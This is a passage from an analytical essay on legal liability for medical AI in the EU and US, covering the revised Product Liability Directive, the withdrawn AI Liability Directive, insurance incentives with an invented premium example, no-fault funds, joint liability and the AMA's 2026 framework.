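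Duffourc and Gerke judged that a claim against anyone was extremely unlikely to succeed in either case. Nobody was at fault, and a court might find no defect either, partly because the system's opaque reasoning could count as outside the manufacturer's control. If a pathologist or radiologist had carelessly made the same mistake, the patient would probably have had a good claim, so using AI would have left the patient with less protection.

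The final directive largely settles the point about control, since a manufacturer who can still supply updates controls the software. It does not specify whether an error by a system that works as designed is a defect.

Suppose the migraine patient lives in the EU, the system goes on sale in 2027, and it wrongly recommends Newdrug. The doctor prescribes the drug, and its side effects cause lasting injury. If competent doctors would have rejected the advice, the patient can sue the doctor. Assume instead that following the system has become accepted practice, so the doctor is not at fault and the patient can claim only against the manufacturer.

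The patient can show that the advice led to the prescription and the drug caused the injury, which may be enough to make the claim plausible. The court then orders the developer to disclose its test results. Suppose the patient has a heart condition that makes Newdrug dangerous, and the results show that the system often recommended the drug to patients with that condition. A defect is now likely, and the injury is typical of it. The patient should probably win without having to explain how the neural network reached its answer, unless the developer can disprove the defect or establish a defence.

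Suppose instead that the system is wrong about one patient in a thousand, its errors follow no pattern, and it does better than most neurologists. Proof may still be excessively difficult, but the patient must show that a defect is likely, and a single wrong answer does not show that. The presumption lowers the standard of proof without changing the definition of a defect. The patient could argue that the public is entitled to expect that a system will not recommend a dangerous drug without giving a reason that a doctor can check. A court might accept this, but doing so would come close to calling every black-box system defective.

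The recital on unexpected behaviour helps more if the system kept learning after sale. A locked system with a known error rate develops no new behaviour, and its rare mistakes are expected, even though nobody can predict which patient they will affect. The gap that Duffourc and Gerke found therefore seems narrower under the final text, but it remains for rare errors by well-tested systems. No court has yet applied the new directive to such a case.

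Product liability offers nothing if the AI correctly recommends Newdrug and the doctor prescribes Oldrug. The software worked, and the doctor followed standard care.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The other 2022 proposal dealt with fault-based claims, including those against hospitals and doctors. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a patient proved that a defendant was at fault, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused the AI's output or its failure to produce one. Member states could have kept or adopted rules more favourable to claimants.

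Suppose a hospital carelessly feeds a system the wrong patient's blood results, and the system misses a dangerous infection. The hospital is clearly at fault, but the patient may be unable to prove that the correct results would have changed the output. The presumption could have removed the need to prove this. It would probably not have helped against a doctor who carelessly accepted the output. Duffourc and Gerke read the proposal as covering mistakes that healthcare providers make before the AI produces its output, but not afterwards.

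The proposal would not have closed the gap either, because it created no new duties of care. The migraine patient whose doctor followed accepted practice would still have had no fault to prove. Its withdrawal mainly hurts patients who can show that someone was careless but cannot trace the effect of that carelessness through a black-box system. They now depend on national rules of proof.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in an effort to simplify EU law and make Europe's economy more competitive, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. MedTech Europe (2022), the medical device industry's trade association, had already argued that existing contract law, national injury law and product liability together covered the risks of personal injury comprehensively. These laws give patients several possible claims, but Duffourc and Gerke's examples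 show how all of them could fail.

### Calls to bring the rules back

In a European Parliament debate on AI in October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal of the liability directive "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that if a phone charger explodes, the manufacturer has to pay, and that AI companies should be treated the same way. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

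The phone charger is an awkward comparison for medical AI, because the revised directive already makes software manufacturers liable without fault. Her demand about testing goes beyond the directive, which applies only once a product is on the market or in service. Recent incidents involving AI agents have driven much of the debate, as Jahangir (2026) explained in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, a podcast episode with the Socialist MEP Brando Benifei and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. A law written with those incidents in mind might do little for a patient whose hospital entered the wrong blood results.

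Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. But the Act regulates how companies build and sell AI and does not itself entitle injured people to compensation. It can help them indirectly, because a court could presume that a product was defective if it broke one of the Act's mandatory safety rules.

That help may not come soon for medical devices. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 treats AI devices that need an outside safety assessment as high-risk, but the EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The 2027 date is for stand-alone systems, and the 2028 date appears to cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, patients who want to use this presumption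 will mostly have to show a breach of the EU's medical device rules.

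## Insurance and other ways to share the risk

Even when the law is clear about who is liable for an injury, a doctor or a small software company can struggle to pay a large claim. Insurance spreads that cost over many policyholders. In a 2022 article, Stern, Minssen and colleagues argued that insurance could also help good medical AI reach patients.

### The case for insurance

Stern and colleagues called the uptake of medical AI "tepid" even for the most compelling products, and attributed this partly to liability. A hospital that cannot tell what an AI error might cost has a reason to delay adopting the technology. Insurance replaces that unknown sum with a premium the hospital can budget for.

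An insurer that covers medical AI has to pay the claims, so it will prefer products that have been shown to be safe and effective. If those products are easier or cheaper to insure, hospitals have a reason to choose them and developers to prove that their software is safe. Stern and colleagues expect manufacturers and clinicians to face less uncertainty, which they predict will lead to more innovation, competition and trust.

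Maliha, Gerke, Cohen and colleagues, a group that did not include Minssen, had already suggested insurance in *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (2021). They listed it among possible reforms, along with changes to the standard of care and special no-fault systems for deciding claims. The 2022 article differs by emphasizing how an insurance market would select between products.

### Whether liability slows adoption

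WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025) summarises a survey answered by 50 of the 53 countries in the World Health Organization's European Region. Four of the 50 (8%) had liability standards for AI in health, and 43 (86%) named legal uncertainty as a barrier to adoption. UN News (2025) reported that nearly all saw clear liability rules as a way to increase uptake.

This supports the premise, but less strongly than it might seem from the percentages. Thirty-nine countries named cost as a barrier, so at least 32 must have named both cost and legal uncertainty. Legal uncertainty can also include doubts about privacy or device regulation, which liability insurance would not remove. Thirty-two countries already used AI-assisted diagnostics, at least 28 of them without liability standards. The answers came from governments, which may not know why a particular hospital rejected a product.

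A policy brief published in *Frontiers in Digital Health* in November 2026 discusses the same region's liability rules. It proposes measures to clarify responsibilities and improve patients' access to redress, according to the abstract in TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Artificial intelligence and liability in health systems across the WHO European region* (2026).

American doctors have adopted AI quickly despite the unsettled law. Pennic (2026), in *AMA Survey*, reported that over 80% used it professionally, up from 38% in 2023. The American Medical Association (AMA), which produced the survey, still maintains that liability concerns "create hesitation around adoption". Use can grow despite these concerns because much of it may be paperwork, where a mistake is less likely to injure anyone.

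Liability seems to matter more for software that acts with less supervision. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between hospitals and leading AI companies over who would control AI agents and answer for their mistakes. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quoted him as saying that hospitals were deeply concerned about using agents for high-risk tasks. The 2022 argument therefore seems to apply better today to hospitals' hesitation over autonomous systems than to medical AI in general.

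### How a premium could favour the safer product

Suppose a hospital group is choosing between two programs to check 200,000 brain scans a year for bleeding. All the figures here are invented. Program A leads to one paid claim per 100,000 scans and program B to one per 40,000. An average claim costs the insurer $400,000, including legal fees, and the insurer adds 25% for expenses, uncertainty and profit.

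| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected paid claims per year | 2 | 5 |
| Expected cost of claims | $800,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Annual premium | $1,000,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Premium per scan | $5.00 | $12.50 |

If the licence for program B is $4 cheaper per scan, program A still costs the hospital $3.50 less per scan overall. The manufacturer of program B has to make it safer or cut the price.

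But the insurer has to know which program is safer. If it cannot tell, and each program has half the market, it might charge everyone the average premium of $8.75. Program B would then be $4 cheaper overall, and hospitals that chose the safer program would be paying for the other one's mistakes. Some of them might drop their insurance, leaving the insurer with riskier customers and a reason to raise premiums again, a problem economists call adverse selection.

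Claims alone would reveal the difference slowly. Even if hospitals used each program on 200,000 scans, program A would have about a one-in-six chance of having at least as many paid claims that year as program B, assuming claims arise independently. Malpractice claims can also take years to resolve, and by then the manufacturer may have replaced the version that caused the injury.

### Whether insurers have the data

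Lawsuits over medical AI are still so rare that insurers have little claims history to work from. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the American think tank CSIS, reports the same problem across AI insurance generally. It cites an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, of whether generative AI meets nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. Generative AI failed three outright: insurers could not establish how often losses would occur or how large they might be, and they knew too little about how their customers were using it.

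A program that only looks for bleeding on brain scans should be easier to insure, because the hospital knows which version it has and researchers can measure how many bleeds it misses. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, built a quantitative model for assessing the risk of an AI diagnostic system. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages after evaluating the tool, and an insurer could do something similar with a medical product.

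An insurer can't set a premium from test results alone. It also has to estimate how many errors doctors will catch, how many of the rest will injure someone, and how many of the injured patients will sue and win. The last estimate depends on unsettled law, so the uncertainty that worries hospitals also makes their insurance hard to price.

Insurers also have to consider how many claims could arrive together. A faulty update can affect every hospital using a program, whereas two surgeons in different cities seldom make the same mistake on the same day. CSIS warns that one failure in a widely used AI model could cause thousands of losses at once, and that no insurer has credibly priced this risk.

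### Exclusions and new cover

Most existing business policies date from before generative AI became common, and CSIS reports that people generally understand them to cover it. But more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI, but the insurer may not have done so. These filings concern business insurance in general, so they are only indirect evidence about medical malpractice cover.

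Some insurers are moving the other way. In June 2026 the specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy. Beazley's underwriters now ask customers how they govern AI before insuring them. But the new products pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. At the hypothetical average of $400,000 per claim, $25 million would cover about 62 claims. That is more than enough for a hospital expecting two claims a year, but a manufacturer could face more than 62 after one bad update.

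Kumar and Cornacchio (2026), of the advisory firm EisnerAmper, find healthcare organisations increasingly unsure which AI risks they can still insure. Yet Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, as Tanner reported. So at least one insurer was willing to cover a product with considerable autonomy, although a single policy is weak evidence of the competitive market that Stern and colleagues had in mind.

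Better data could help such a market develop. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the aviation safety reporting system, and licensed organisations to verify companies' safety claims. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* likewise calls for a system to investigate accidents involving medical AI and share the findings. Insurers that could see near misses as well as paid claims would not have to wait years to distinguish the risks of different programs.

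### Why insurers may not reward safety

CSIS gives examples of insurers making other technologies safer. For instance, American car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification insurers needed to make their customers safer. It still became a working market, so medical AI insurance could also become one without doing much to favour good products.

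Insurance can reduce the incentive to be careful. A hospital that knows its insurer will pay may spend less on checking the software, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can limit this by making the hospital pay the first part of each claim or by requiring regular tests, but then they have to check that the hospital does the tests.

The argument would have another weakness even if insurers had perfect data, because they pay for successful claims and many injuries never lead to one. If a black-box system makes an error for which no one is liable, the injury costs the insurer nothing. A program whose mistakes are hard to prove could therefore be cheaper to insure than a slightly safer one that keeps clear records. Premiums would reward safety only to the extent that liability law lets injured patients recover damages.

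Malpractice insurance could also reinforce doctors' incentive to use AI only to confirm standard treatment. An insurer that expects to lose a case whenever Newdrug injures a migraine patient may tell doctors not to follow the software's advice, even if Newdrug would help more patients overall.

### Alternatives to insurance

Insurance makes it more likely that there will be money to pay a successful claim, but the patient still has to meet the same requirements of proof. Some alternatives would change those requirements.

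| Arrangement | Who pays | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | The liable party's insurer | Usually fault or a defect, and causation |
| No-fault fund | A fund, which a levy could finance | That medical AI caused the injury |
| Common enterprise liability | Doctor, hospital and manufacturer together | That their joint use of AI caused the injury |
| AMA's division of responsibility | Whoever was responsible for the failure | A valid claim against that party |

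Minssen raised the idea of a fund before he wrote about insurance. In *AI in Health & Life Sciences & the Medicus L(ex) Machina* (2019), an article for the law firm Setterwalls, he asked whether there should be "international funds" to pay damages when AI makes mistakes, and whether developers should write liability rules into the code of their algorithms. He said these questions were not easy and answered neither. In the abstract of their 2020 chapter, Minssen, Gerke and Cohen endorse none of the arrangements in the table.

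### A no-fault fund

In an October 2025 article, *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie proposes a fund modelled on the American programme for vaccine injuries. An excise tax on vaccines finances that programme. Claimants do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. If their injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise they have to prove causation.

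Sie argues from civil recourse theory, which holds that injury law exists to let the victim of a wrong hold the wrongdoer to account. On this theory, a patient has not been wronged if nobody breached a duty to them, however severe the injury. Sie therefore thinks that courts should not stretch liability to cover such cases and that a fund should compensate the patients instead.

A fund would help the patients Duffourc and Gerke worry about, who are injured by a black-box error that was nobody's fault. The comparison with vaccines is weaker on causation. A vaccine injury is usually a new illness in a previously healthy person, and doctors can list the illnesses to look for, whereas an AI injury is often the worsening of a disease the patient already had. The patient with the missed haemorrhage would still have to show that the program's error delayed treatment and that earlier treatment would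 have helped.

The fund would also need a justification for paying when software makes a blameless mistake but not when a radiologist working alone makes the same one. New Zealand and the Nordic countries largely avoid this problem because their schemes compensate many treatment injuries without proof of negligence, whether or not AI was involved.

Sie's proposal and the insurance argument conflict most over incentives. Sie does not want concerns about liability to deter those who develop and use medical AI. But if every manufacturer paid the same levy per scan, the levy would not make program B more expensive to use than program A, and program B's manufacturer would lose a financial reason to improve it. The fund could charge more for riskier products, but it would then need the same data as an insurer. It might be better able to collect that data, since patients could make claims more easily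 and the fund would learn of injuries that never reach a court.

### Joint liability

In 2014, the legal scholar David Vladeck suggested common enterprise liability for the companies behind driverless cars. A medical version would treat the doctor, hospital and manufacturer as a single enterprise. The patient could claim the full amount from any of them without showing whose error caused the injury, and they would then divide the cost among themselves.

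This directly addresses the case where the radiologist, hospital and manufacturer all blame one another. It also keeps the cost with those who choose and build the software, so they have a reason to make it safer. But a doctor who had done nothing wrong could have to pay for a defect in the software and then try to recover the money from its manufacturer. A hospital could probably do that, but an independent doctor might not be able to, and doctors might then refuse to use AI at all.

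Sie rejects strict enterprise liability because it makes people pay even if they did not wrong the patient. That objection is strongest where a court would have to invent the rule. A legislature can impose liability without fault when it thinks businesses should bear the cost of the risks they create, as the EU has done for defective products. Lawmakers could also limit joint liability to hospitals and manufacturers, which would protect doctors but still spare the patient from tracing the error.

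### The AMA's framework and indemnity clauses

In October 2026 the AMA published a framework dividing responsibility among doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors should not be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when much of its development and deployment is beyond their control. According to Tanner, the framework's general principle is that whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm should be accountable.

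In the case of the missed haemorrhage, this would make the manufacturer responsible for poor training data and the hospital for running the program on an unsuitable scanner, while the radiologist would remain responsible for a careless reading. This division is sensible when the cause is known, but it does not help a patient who cannot find out what went wrong. The AMA represents doctors, so it clearly has an interest in moving liability to others, but that interest does not affect whether its argument about control is sound.

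*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnity clauses in contracts with AI vendors. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. A hospital that has indemnified the manufacturer may have to reimburse it for compensation paid to a patient, even when the software was at fault. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive prevents contracts from reducing what the manufacturer owes the patient, but a contract may still determine which company ultimately bears the cost.

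Such clauses can weaken the effect that Stern and colleagues want from insurance. If hospitals indemnify the manufacturer of program B, the manufacturer's insurer has few claims to pay and little reason to raise its premium. The hospitals' insurers could instead charge more for the use of program B, and hospitals could then switch to program A. But this works only if those insurers price each program separately, because a single premium for everything a hospital does would hide the cost of program B's errors.

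A vendor can also limit its responsibility by contract. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises healthcare organisations to take advantage of a "buyer's market" by asking developers to indemnify them, carry adequate insurance and drop the disclaimers in their terms of use. A large hospital group may succeed, but a small practice has less bargaining power and may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

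In November the AMA called for laws that would require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Compulsory insurance would protect patients who win a case against a start-up that cannot pay. The disclosures would help insurers distinguish safe products from dangerous ones. But if insurers refused to cover a type of medical AI, the insurance requirement would keep all products of that type off the market, including any that were safer than current care but too new to have a track record.
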